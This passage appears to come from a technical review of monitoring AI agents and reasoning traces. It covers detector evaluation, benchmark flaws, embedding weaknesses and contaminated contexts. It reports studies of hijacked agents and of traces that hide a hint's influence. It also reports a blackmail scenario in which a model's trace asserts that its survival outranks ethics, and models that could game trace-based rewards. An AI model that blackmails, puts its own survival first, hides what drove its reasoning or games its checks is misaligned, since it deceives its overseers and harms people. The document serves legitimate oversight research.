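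Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark of hijacked agents, and tested them on recorded agent runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. The AUROCs were between 0.473 and 0.520, no better than chance. The same types of detector reached 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo. The benchmarks also use different tools, tasks and definitions of a successful attack, so the synthetic data may not be the only cause of the gap.

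Both benchmarks contain clues that have little to do with an agent's behaviour. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appears in 74% of benign runs but only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, searching for five fixed attack phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Abbasi and colleagues did not train on either benchmark, did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. This criterion may be closer to what makes a run bad than the wording of a particular dataset is, although the developers may have refined the monitor with AgentDojo in mind.

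*OpenClawBench* is a better test of natural faults because nobody planted the faults in its runs. Its labels mark 14.8% of the test runs as faulty. GPT-5.4, without training examples, caught 81% of these but flagged 42% of all runs. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the labels also caught 81% but flagged only 18% of runs, so the training mainly reduced false alarms.

GPT-5.4 did poorly partly because its prompt did not define what the benchmark counts as a fault. Adding the written definitions raised its F1 score against human labels from 0.286 to 0.557. An untrained detector's false alarms may therefore be partly due to a mismatch between its criteria for abnormality and the benchmark's.

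### How many alarms are real?

Suppose 10 of 100,000 traces are bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad traces and flags 1% of normal ones. It catches 9 bad traces and flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 normal ones. Only 9 of its 1,009 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. In general,

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of traces that are bad, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate.

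For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 9 false alarms among the 99,990 normal traces, a false-alarm rate of 0.009%, or about 1 in 11,000. Even if the detector raised no false alarms in testing, an analyst would need about 33,000 normal traces to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.009%.

The next table applies the formula to the detectors above, on the optimistic assumption that their recall and false-alarm rates would stay the same in use.

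| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Real alarms if 10 in 100,000 are bad | Real alarms if 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 91% |
| Trajectory Guard, synthetic tests | 91% | 5% | 0.2% | 67% |
| TraceAegis, patient runs | 96% | 3% | 0.3% | 76% |
| TrajAD | 82% | 17% | 0.05% | 35% |
| Gemma model, *OpenClawBench* | 81% | 7% | 0.1% | 55% |

These detectors could be useful for common faults, such as the process errors in *OpenClawBench*, but nearly all their alarms for rare events would be false.

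AUROC doesn't depend on how common bad traces are, so it doesn't show how many alarms would be false. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2%, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real. That share also depends on the choice of normal runs. It was 11.7% when they were all plainly harmless and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks.

Alarms can save work even when most of them are false. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each trace, checking 1,009 alarms takes 168 hours, compared with almost 17,000 hours for all 100,000 traces. A second detector could reduce the work further. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 8 bad and 10 normal traces would remain, and 45% of the alarms would be real. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a security patch that resembles an attack may well trigger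 both detectors.

### Old benchmark flaws in new data

Research on ordinary time series had similar problems. Wu and Keogh solved 316 of the 367 series in a popular Yahoo benchmark with one line of code, although they tuned its settings to each series. They also found inconsistent labels, unrealistically many anomalies, and anomalies clustered near the end of a series.

Lenient scoring also made results look better. Under a rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags any point in an anomalous stretch gets credit for the whole stretch. A detector that flags 5% of time steps at random has a 99.4% chance of hitting an anomaly that lasts 100 steps. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the rule raises the F1 score of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

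Wu and Keogh released a new archive with exactly one anomaly per series. Liu and Paparrizos objected that real series often have several, and built TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 checked series from 40 datasets. Its main score, VUS-PR, averages precision over many alarm thresholds and allows for small errors in timing. Simple statistical methods often beat neural networks on TSB-AD. Newer work such as *PaAno* (2026) has adopted the benchmark and dropped point adjustment. *LEAP* (2026) reports that the best published VUS-PR on series with several variables is about 0.48 out of 1.

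The new scores have weaknesses too. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them with random detectors. A single random attempt rarely did well under any of them. But the best of 41 attempts came within 10% of the best real detector on 60% of series under a score related to the AUROC, and on only 8% under VUS-PR.

Several of the old flaws have returned in trace benchmarks:

| Flaw | Ordinary time series | Traces |
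|---|---|---|
| Trivial anomalies | One line of code solves most Yahoo series | Five phrases identify nearly all AgentDojo attacks |
| Doubtful labels | Thanksgiving is an anomaly but Labor Day is not | Annotators disagree on almost as many *OpenClawBench* runs as they finally label faulty |
| Too many anomalies | Over half of some test series | 16% to 86% of the test samples in the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited |
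| Predictable position | Often near the end | Models could often guess the faulty step in TrajAD's data |
| Lenient scoring | Point adjustment | Recall on test sets without normal runs |

Liu and colleagues found in early tests that models scored up to about 71.5% for naming the faulty step, often without identifying the fault, so they also required the models to reproduce the step's content.

### After a model update

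An update to a model can make an old baseline misleading. Suppose the scores of normal traces follow a bell curve, and the threshold flags the top 1%. If the new model's scores are one standard deviation higher on average, the same threshold flags 9.2% of normal traces. In 100,000 normal traces, false alarms rise from about 1,000 to 9,200, even if the new model makes no more mistakes than the old one.

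The effect depends on the detector. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a detector on runs from five of their six models and tested it on the sixth, gpt-oss-20b. Its F1 score was 0.767, compared with 0.793 when the training data included runs from that model. All the runs used the same family of tasks, so this test is easier than one where an update also changes an agent's tools.

New tools can make a threshold fail even when the detector still ranks runs well. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, one detector kept an AUROC above 0.90 in every new domain, but its false-alarm rate at the old threshold rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6%. Resetting the threshold to produce the usual number of alarms keeps the reviewers' workload steady but can hide a loss of accuracy. After such a reset, another detector caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

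A rise in alarms may also mean that more runs are faulty. In *OpenClawBench*, 8% of the test runs from GLM-4.5-Air were faulty, compared with 20% of those from DeepSeek-R1. An analyst can investigate by running the same prompts through the old and new models, repeating the positive and negative controls, and reading a sample of the alarms. Rebuilding the baseline from the new model's runs without these checks is risky, because a fault that appears in most of them would then count as normal.

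## Does similar text mean similar reasoning?

A detector that flags unusual traces reveals something about a model's reasoning only if the text is tied to the computation behind it. But a model can write similar traces when it reached its answers differently, or different traces when the same computation settled the answer.

Two traces can read alike even when a hint influenced only one of them. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." On 40 questions, the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer it named by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked a trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Such a trace looks like an ordinary argument for that answer, much as if the model had made the mistake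 without a hint.

Conversely, traces with very different text may reflect similar reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a logic puzzle on which a 32-billion-parameter model's internal probability for the correct answer was already above 0.8 after the first step. The model then wrote more than 30 further steps, each of which changed that probability by less than 0.01. A trace that stopped after the first step would be over 30 edits away from this one, although the same early computation may have settled both answers.

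Numerical signals can mislead in the same way, as with the two traces that had identical entropy but favoured different answers.

### What embeddings miss

Many methods for comparing reasoning traces match steps by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Embedding models learn mainly to place texts on the same topic close together. Adding a negation or a wrong number to a step leaves its topic and nearly all its words unchanged. The altered step can therefore score as more similar to the original than a faithful paraphrase, which may replace most of the words.

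*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested an embedding model with 80 million parameters on 8,327 passages. Each passage came with a near-copy that had one wrong fact, such as beryllium instead of magnesium, and a rewrite that kept all the facts. The near-copy scored as more similar to the original than the rewrite did in 99.58% of cases, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the rewrites. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which makes this test harsher than most comparisons of reasoning steps. But even among the shortest rewrites, the near-copies scored higher on average.

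Cosine similarity can also miss negation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical sentences raised their cosine similarity from 0.96 to 0.98. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a working safety check that compares rewritten instructions with the originals and raises an alarm when their similarity falls below 0.60. The check caught none of 56 changes in meaning, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.96.

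Embeddings do contain some information about meaning. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original. The two best of nine set-ups separated reversals from paraphrases with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90, although with only ten pairs per condition. Wording normally affects the cosine so much that it hides this information.

Embedding models compare numbers poorly, which is a particular problem for mathematical traces. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in the number (here, a 20% stake or a 5% stake). The models put the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) found that two popular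 models place "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the strings look more alike. Analysts comparing calculations should therefore check the numbers separately, as Xie and colleagues did for financial problems.

### Shared prompts and shared style

Two traces for the same problem share a topic and much of their vocabulary, even if they solve it in different ways. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured this effect in answers to open-ended prompts. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Between 20% and 32% of these same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold that an earlier study had used as a sign that models were converging. If traces behave similarly, the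 noise floor should be measured on traces that take different approaches to the same problem, because traces for other problems would set it far too low.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared responses from 18 models. It rescaled each measure so that 1 means responses from different models are as similar as responses from the same model, and 0 means they are no more similar than random pairs. Embedding similarity was 0.905, but BLEU, which measures overlap in exact wording, was 0.341.

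Shared style probably explains part of the high embedding score. The models used similar mixtures of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech (0.715 on the same scale), and pairs with similar grammar tended to have similar embeddings. But the models opened and closed their responses very differently. Neither study separates the effect of style from that of content.

Comparing responses sentence by sentence captures similarity in meaning better than comparing them whole. On 90 pairs of responses, sentence-by-sentence matching had a rank correlation of 0.61 with people's ratings of that similarity, compared with 0.42 for whole-response embeddings from the same model.

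### When does the model settle on an answer?

Even a perfect comparison of meaning would not show whether the text reflects the model's computation. Li and colleagues tested part of this question by checking whether the model settles on its answer at the same step as the text reaches it. They studied nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning, science and general knowledge.

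At the end of each step, they applied the model's own final conversion from hidden states to token probabilities, a technique called the logit lens. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. A program separately checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The agreement score is the share of steps at which the two tests give the same result:

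$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[p_t > 0.3] = a_t\,\big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the correct answer after step $t$, and $a_t$ is 1 if the text contains that answer by then and 0 otherwise. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the answer first appears in step 4. The tests agree at steps 1 and 4, so agreement is 50%.

The average over all models and benchmarks was 61.9%, with individual results ranging from 4.4% to 91.6%. On one general-knowledge benchmark, two Qwen2.5 models that differ mainly in size scored 19% and 90%. Such a large gap may partly reflect how the models format their answers.

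Li and colleagues checked the logit lens in three ways:

- A version with trained corrections for each layer, the tuned lens, gave the same result at least 99.2% of the time in four tests.
- Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt and lets the model put it into words, agreed on about 75% of steps. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes detected the answer and the logit lens did not, so the logit lens probably misses some commitments.
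- Removing the answer's direction from the hidden state changed whether the final answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, which suggests that the signal affects the output.

The last figure comes from only 20 problems and the strongest of four settings. At high strength, the model sometimes wrote only fragments of the answer word, so damage to its writing may explain part of the effect.

The paper mainly interprets its results as evidence that models often settle on an answer and then keep writing. It classes 58.0% of the detected mismatches as "confabulated steps" of this sort. However, the definition covers any mismatch in which the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02, including steps where the text already mentions the answer but the measured probability stays low. About 85% of these steps come from traces in which commitment did not precede the text by two or more steps.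 A closer check of 1,704 confabulated steps found that the model stayed committed throughout, but the full data contain roughly 100,000 such steps. The 61.9% figure therefore shows that the two signals often disagree, but it doesn't show that the model usually settles first.

Agreement also tended to be lower where writing a trace improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and benchmark. This result depends on ProsQA, a set of puzzles that require finding a path through a network of facts. Without ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09. Models solved almost none of these puzzles without a trace and more than 94% with one, while agreement stayed below 35%. The first few written steps may be enough to solve the puzzles, with the rest repeating them. Models could also have scored near zero without a trace because they often failed to answer in the expected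 form.

### Can text reveal which traces lead to harmful answers?

Two posts on the forum LessWrong examine a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment.

In *bert is only very slightly better than regex as a cot monitor*, the model answered 1,000 legal and 1,000 security prompts six times each. The author kept the prompts that led to both aligned and misaligned answers, then trained classifiers to predict from the trace whether an answer was aligned or misaligned. A word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 0.591, and ModernBERT, a neural network for classifying text, reached 0.599.

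When the author shuffled the labels among traces for the same prompt, the AUROC was still 0.569. This chance level is above 0.5 because some prompts lead to misaligned answers more often, and a classifier can infer the topic of a prompt from its trace. The classifiers therefore gained only 0.02 to 0.03 in AUROC from anything beyond the topic.

The follow-up, *prefilling an emergently misaligned model with reasoning traces that produced misaligned answers*, used 300 questions that had produced both types of answer. For each question, the author gave the model four existing traces as if it had just written them, and sampled four continuations from each. That makes up to 1,200 answers for each kind of trace:

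| Source of the trace | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.3% |
| Same question, aligned answer | 54.3% |
| Same question, misaligned answer | 65.2% |
| Different question, aligned answer | 70.1% |
| Different question, misaligned answer | 69.9% |

The post reports an effect of 7.9%, but its table shows a rise from 54.3% to 65.2%, which is 10.9 percentage points, or 20% in relative terms.

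The traces contain information about the coming answer that the classifiers missed. But the classifiers looked for patterns that hold across questions, and the effect disappeared when the trace came from another question. A trace might settle on one particular piece of bad legal advice, which a person could notice. Neither experiment had people or a capable language model read the traces, so the second post goes too far in concluding that text monitoring can't detect these traces.

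If the risk of a misaligned answer varies smoothly between traces, a gap of 10.9 points would also limit even a perfect monitor to an AUROC of roughly 0.7 on traces for the same question, because whether the answer is misaligned also depends on chance after the trace ends.

### Changing a step and watching the answer

Supplying a trace and sampling the answer is a causal test, because the analyst changes the text and observes what follows. The same approach works for single steps, but the result depends on where the replacement text comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into traces from a scenario in which models can resort to blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in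 some cases eliminated blackmail. Editing a trace by hand can therefore make its steps look less important than they are.

To measure the importance of sentence $S_i$, Macar and colleagues cut the trace just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations whose next sentence $T_i$ had a different meaning, and compared the outcomes with those that followed the original sentence:

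$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$A$ is the outcome with the original sentence, and $A'$ is the outcome without it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is 0 if both have the same distribution. Because a model often returns to a deleted idea, the team also kept resampling until the idea appeared nowhere in the trace, and counted the rounds this took.

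Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them had little effect on the outcome. The divergence was only 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points with two equally likely outcomes. Sentences about planning the blackmail had more influence, although a person comparing traces might well find the survival statements the most alarming difference.

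*Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling on reasoning problems and found that sentences about planning or managing uncertainty mattered more than sentences that carried out computations. This finding is a reason to give planning and uncertainty steps extra weight in edit distance.

Resampling can also trace the influence of a hint. Macar and colleagues took traces generated with the hint and copied longer and longer openings of them into prompts without it. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the copied part grew, usually without a sudden jump. The hint's influence was spread over many ordinary-looking sentences in the text.

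These tests still depend partly on text similarity. Macar and colleagues used the cosine similarity of embeddings to decide whether a new sentence had a different meaning, so their method could treat a sentence and its negation as the same idea.

Li and colleagues replaced the text of confabulated steps with text from other traces. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced other steps. When they cut traces at confabulated steps and made the model answer, accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. But they had chosen the confabulated step with the highest probability for the correct answer, so a random cut would often come before the model had worked out the answer. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points.

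### Tasks that a model can't do without a trace

The best argument for continuing to read traces is that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing. The model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so the text must contain information the answer depends on. In Li and colleagues' study, five models averaged 27.0% accuracy without a trace and 68.6% with one. On a symbolic logic benchmark, replacing even a supposedly confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

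In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate the reasoning text has to be by training small models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems for which a program can check every step. Some models learned from correct traces, some from traces with shuffled tokens, and some from traces that belonged to other problems. The table shows their accuracy on problems that need 15 operations, the most in any training problem, and on problems that need 20 or 23.

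| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so traces about the wrong problem are almost useless for hard problems. They do little harm on easy ones, since the model trained on them still solved nearly every problem with four or fewer operations and 82% of all problems with up to 15.

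However, a trace can be useful without being a valid argument. The model trained on 10% shuffled traces did as well as the one trained on correct traces, although none of the traces it produced passed the checker. Even for the model trained on correct traces, 31.6% of the correct answers on the hardest problems came with invalid traces. Over half of these invalid traces had no errors in syntax or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

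In one of the paper's examples, a correct step adds an animal's 21 salivary glands to its 18 ilea. Using the number of manatees instead of the number of glands would be wrong, but both numbers are 21, so the arithmetic would be the same. Comparing labels or numbers would miss this error.

These results support reading traces for evidence on hard tasks, but they don't support treating every step as a record of how the model reached its answer. Trace validity also declined as problems became harder than those in training, which is where traces might matter most for monitoring.

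### When a trace metric becomes a training target

Using a trace metric as a reward in reinforcement learning could further weaken the link between text and reasoning, because the form of a trace is often easier to change than the reasoning. If traces with the pattern PCVA receive a higher reward, a model can get the V by writing "Let me check: this is correct" without checking anything. TACReward has this weakness because it scores only labels and their order. Park and colleagues' toxicity model may show a milder version of the problem, since its closeness to the reference improved much more than its biology.

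Using a language model to judge the steps doesn't necessarily help. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested three such judges on mathematical solutions:

| Change to the solution | Accepted by the three judges |
|---|---|
| One wrong number in the middle | 93%, 98% and 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18%, 34% and 71% |

The wrong number in the middle did not change the acceptance rates. When the steps were also changed to match the wrong final answer, acceptance by the first two judges rose to 25% and 54%, even though more of the reasoning was wrong. These two judges mainly checked whether the steps and the answer agreed. Training a model on their verdicts would strongly reward making solutions consistent but do little to reward correcting the steps.

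The shuffling experiment and the test of judges revealed weaknesses that models could learn to exploit in training, but neither used a trace metric as a reward, so they don't show how often this happens. Researchers could measure this on the artificial word problems by rewarding one group of models for a trace metric and another only for correct answers, then comparing how many traces in each group pass the step checker. The reward would have to exclude the checker, or the models could learn to exploit its gaps too.

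## Can comparing traces reveal a contaminated context?

Trace comparison is better suited to detecting context contamination than sandbagging or scheming, because an analyst can remove the suspect material and run the same question again. The second run serves as a control because the problem's difficulty and topic, which confounded many of the measures described so far, are the same in both runs.

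One run with the suspect material and one without it aren't enough, because a model's traces vary from run to run. Suppose an analyst collects five traces of each kind and finds that traces from different groups are further apart on average than traces from the same group. There are 126 ways to divide ten traces into two groups of five. If the material has no effect, the true division has a 1 in 126 (0.8%) chance of showing the largest gap.

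Such a test can show that the material changed the reasoning, but not that the change was wrong. A user's heart condition, for example, should affect advice about exercise. The analyst has to know from another source that the material is false or irrelevant.

### Irrelevant facts about the user

DRIFTLENS, the method that labels each step by the value it appeals to, tests how models react to personal details. Fang and colleagues collected questions from seven public sources and removed those with a checkable answer or an answer that depends on who is asking. They kept the 422 questions that all three annotators accepted. Before each question, they added a line such as "I have a distinctive nose", much as an assistant with a memory feature might. They dropped the 13% of cases where annotators judged that the detail might be relevant to the question.

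The prompt asks for numbered steps, and a language model, Qwen3-235B, labels them. The first drift score is the DTW distance from the trace without the personal detail, divided by the number of steps in the longer trace. The second combines edit distance with a comparison of label frequencies:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\max(n, m)} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot d_{\text{JS}}$$

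Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of steps. The Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if the labels occur in the same proportions and 1 if the traces have no label in common.

One question is how to tell a balding man kindly that he would do better to shave his head. Without the personal detail, all three steps had the label "cultural respect and tradition". Adding the detail, a distinctive nose, changed the third label to "social equity and justice". That gives 0.33 on the first score and 0.39 on the second.

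On Claude Sonnet 4.6, meaningless prefixes such as "Uh," or a few dots raised the DTW score 11.3% above the noise floor, which is the drift with nothing added to the question, but this rise was not statistically significant. Descriptions of major life events, such as a divorce or a serious illness, raised it by 77.8%, and irrelevant personal details raised it by roughly 30% to 50%. Both controls had less effect on the much smaller Qwen3-4B, where the prefixes raised the score by 2.0% and the life events by 23.2%.

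All ten categories of personal detail caused significant drift in all four models. The next table gives the effect sizes in standard deviations. The last column gives the equivalent AUROCs, assuming that drift scores with and without the details follow bell curves of equal width.

| Model | Effect size | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75–0.98 | 0.70–0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77–0.90 | 0.71–0.74 |
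| gpt-oss-120b | 0.35–0.49 | 0.60–0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37–0.49 | 0.60–0.64 |

The effect is therefore clear across hundreds of questions, but a single pair of traces would be weak evidence that a personal detail had influenced the model. Statements about being transgender and about disability usually had some of the largest effects, while statements about education and age tended to have smaller ones.

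The controls don't rule out prefix length as a cause of some of the drift. The meaningless prefixes are a few characters long, most personal details are one sentence, and the life events take several sentences. Drift rises in the same order. Neutral prefixes of similar length, such as a sentence about the weather and a paragraph about the history of a bridge, would separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

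### How much of the drift comes from the labels?

Fang and colleagues report over 83% agreement between labelling models, but their table for 500 questions lists 75.0%, 77.5% and 79.8% for the three pairs. The model they used for the main results gave the same label 91% of the time when it labelled the same steps twice. Relabelling alone could therefore produce a DTW score of up to about 0.09, which is sizeable compared with the 0.242 that Qwen3-4B averaged in the team's training experiments. But the same noise also raises the noise floor, so it can't explain the drift above the floor unless personal details make steps harder to label.

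The two drift scores ranked 14 conditions almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.985 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.937 for Qwen3-4B. Fang and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the scores are valid. However, both scores use the same labels from the same model, and half of the second score is an edit distance, which often equals the DTW distance when two traces are short and equally long. The agreement shows that the choice of score mattered little here, but it doesn't test whether the labels are correct.

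One of the paper's examples suggests that the labels can make reasoning steps look far more different than they are. A user asks whether it was wrong to ask a new neighbour if her African children were adopted. Without a personal detail, the model answers yes, and all its steps are labelled "cultural respect and tradition". When the user also claims to be conventionally attractive, the model answers no. Its three steps never mention attractiveness and still describe the question as sensitive and possibly intrusive, but they are all labelled "emotional depth and authentic connection". Both drift scores reach their maximum of 1, although the steps differ far less than their labels do.

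After training to reduce drift, the model answers yes again. In two of its three steps it now discusses the user's attractiveness, and in one it speculates that this led the user to assess the neighbour's family. All three labels match the original ones, so both scores are a perfect 0 even though the trace dwells on the irrelevant fact.

### DTW as a training reward

That training used the DTW score as a reward. For each question, a language model picked a good answer and labelled its steps. The model in training got a higher reward for staying close to those labels when an irrelevant detail was present. With this reward alone, Qwen3-4B's average DTW score fell only from 0.242 to 0.239. Adding a reward for writing in the required format lowered it to 0.229. No run used only the format reward, so most of the reduction may come from better formatting.

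Human raters also judged whether the added detail had influenced the reasoning. For Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), both versions of the training lowered the DTW score, but the share of undistracted responses fell by 15.4 percentage points. That share rose by 13.3 points for Gemma 2 and 2.0 for Qwen3-4B. Training on pairs of better and worse responses, without DTW, raised it for all three models. A lower DTW score doesn't guarantee that a model ignores the added detail.

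### Wrong attempts in the context

Many systems show a model its previous attempt and ask for a better one. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that attempt is wrong. They gave 11 models problems from eight benchmarks, either alone or with one or two incorrect drafts, and sampled 16 solutions per problem. They took the drafts from strong open-weight models and kept only problems that those models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. In the prompt, they told the tested models to check each draft before solving the problem.

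This selection of results includes Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24 using four given numbers once each.

| Model | Benchmark | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | AIME25 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME25 | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME25 | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME25 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
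| gpt-oss-20b | Game of 24 | 78.3% | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |

Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points on mathematics and often more elsewhere. The evidence for the strongest models is limited because only 13 AIME25 problems passed the selection, so GPT-5's drop amounts to less than one problem. The Game of 24 results are much more reliable because they cover 653 puzzles. The longer prompt can't fully explain the drops, because correct drafts generally improved accuracy.

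The effect can build up over several rounds. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its previous answer, its accuracy declined, while a majority vote over independent attempts kept improving.

### Comparing the structure of old and new solutions

Game of 24 allows an exact comparison because every solution is a tree, with numbers at the ends of the branches and operations where the branches join. Tree edit distance extends edit distance to trees by counting the nodes to insert, delete or relabel. Suppose the numbers are 1, 1, 4 and 6, and the wrong draft is (6 × 4) + 1 + 1 = 26. The correct solution (6 × 4) + 1 − 1 is one edit away from the draft, because only the last plus changes to a minus. The solution (4 + 1 − 1) × 6 is also correct but is several edits away.

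Cheng and colleagues compared solutions that the same model wrote with and without seeing a wrong draft, measuring each solution's distance from the draft. Across the models, the solutions written after seeing the draft were closer to it. This is better evidence of the draft's influence than a fall in accuracy, which could have other causes, such as the model putting its effort into checking.

Two things complicate the interpretation. The prompt allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft, so some similarity is legitimate. Wrong solutions may also resemble each other even if the model never saw the draft. Comparing solutions only when both are wrong or both are correct would remove the second problem.

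### Why recognising the error didn't remove its effect

To test whether the models had simply failed to notice the errors, Cheng and colleagues labelled the draft as incorrect in the prompt and warned against copying it. Accuracy still fell substantially on every benchmark except MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests knowledge, and solutions to Game of 24 were still closer to the draft than solutions written without it.

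They also separately examined runs in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. In these runs, the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft. But gpt-oss-20b scored 28.5% on the selected problems from AIME24, the 2024 contest, compared with 51.9% without a draft. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the filtered runs are not spread evenly over the problems. Even so, correctly judging a draft to be wrong doesn't guarantee that the model will reason free of its influence.

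The likely reason is that the draft stays in the context after the verdict, so the model can still draw on it at every later token. Cheng and colleagues suggest that current models have no way to reset their reasoning after rejecting something, though they did not trace the mechanism inside a model. A sentence such as "the draft is wrong" in a trace is therefore poor evidence that the draft no longer influences the model.

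To teach gpt-oss-20b to start again, the team trained it on examples in which a correct rejection of the draft was followed by a solution written without it. With one wrong draft, accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME24, but by 2 to 7 points on three other contests. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

### Irrelevant text that shortens the reasoning

Material can also affect a trace without leaving any of its content there. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated exchange with a user, or together with a second problem. These are their results for Shakespeare on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems:

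| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Tokens, alone | Tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

The study's largest reduction in trace length was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on science questions that followed an unrelated exchange. The one exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote slightly longer traces on the olympiad problems after such an exchange.

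Rodionov and colleagues read traces from Qwen3-32B and found only brief remarks that the extra text was irrelevant. The model stopped checking sooner but didn't seem confused about the task. On MATH500, the part of the trace before the first candidate answer shrank by 12.4%, while the part after it shrank by 36.1%. Labels for each sentence also showed that after stating a final answer, the model ended its reasoning 68% of the time with Shakespeare in the prompt and 57% without.

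Shorter traces might contain fewer checks for a reason other than the irrelevant text in the prompt, such as the model having found an easier solution. To rule this out, the researchers cut the last 64 tokens from traces and had the model write 64 new ones. The text before the cut was identical each time, and only the amount of irrelevant text in the prompt differed.

| Irrelevant text | Reasoning ends | "Wait" appears | "Alternatively" appears |
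|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 17% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 11% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 5% |

Ending a trace leaves less room for such words, but that alone would lower the figure for "Alternatively" only to about 12%. So the irrelevant text itself made the model less likely to reconsider. It also made the model more confident. When asked to rate its partial solutions, Qwen3-32B gave the top rating to 62% of its ordinary traces with only the problem in the prompt, and to 90% of the same traces with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text added.

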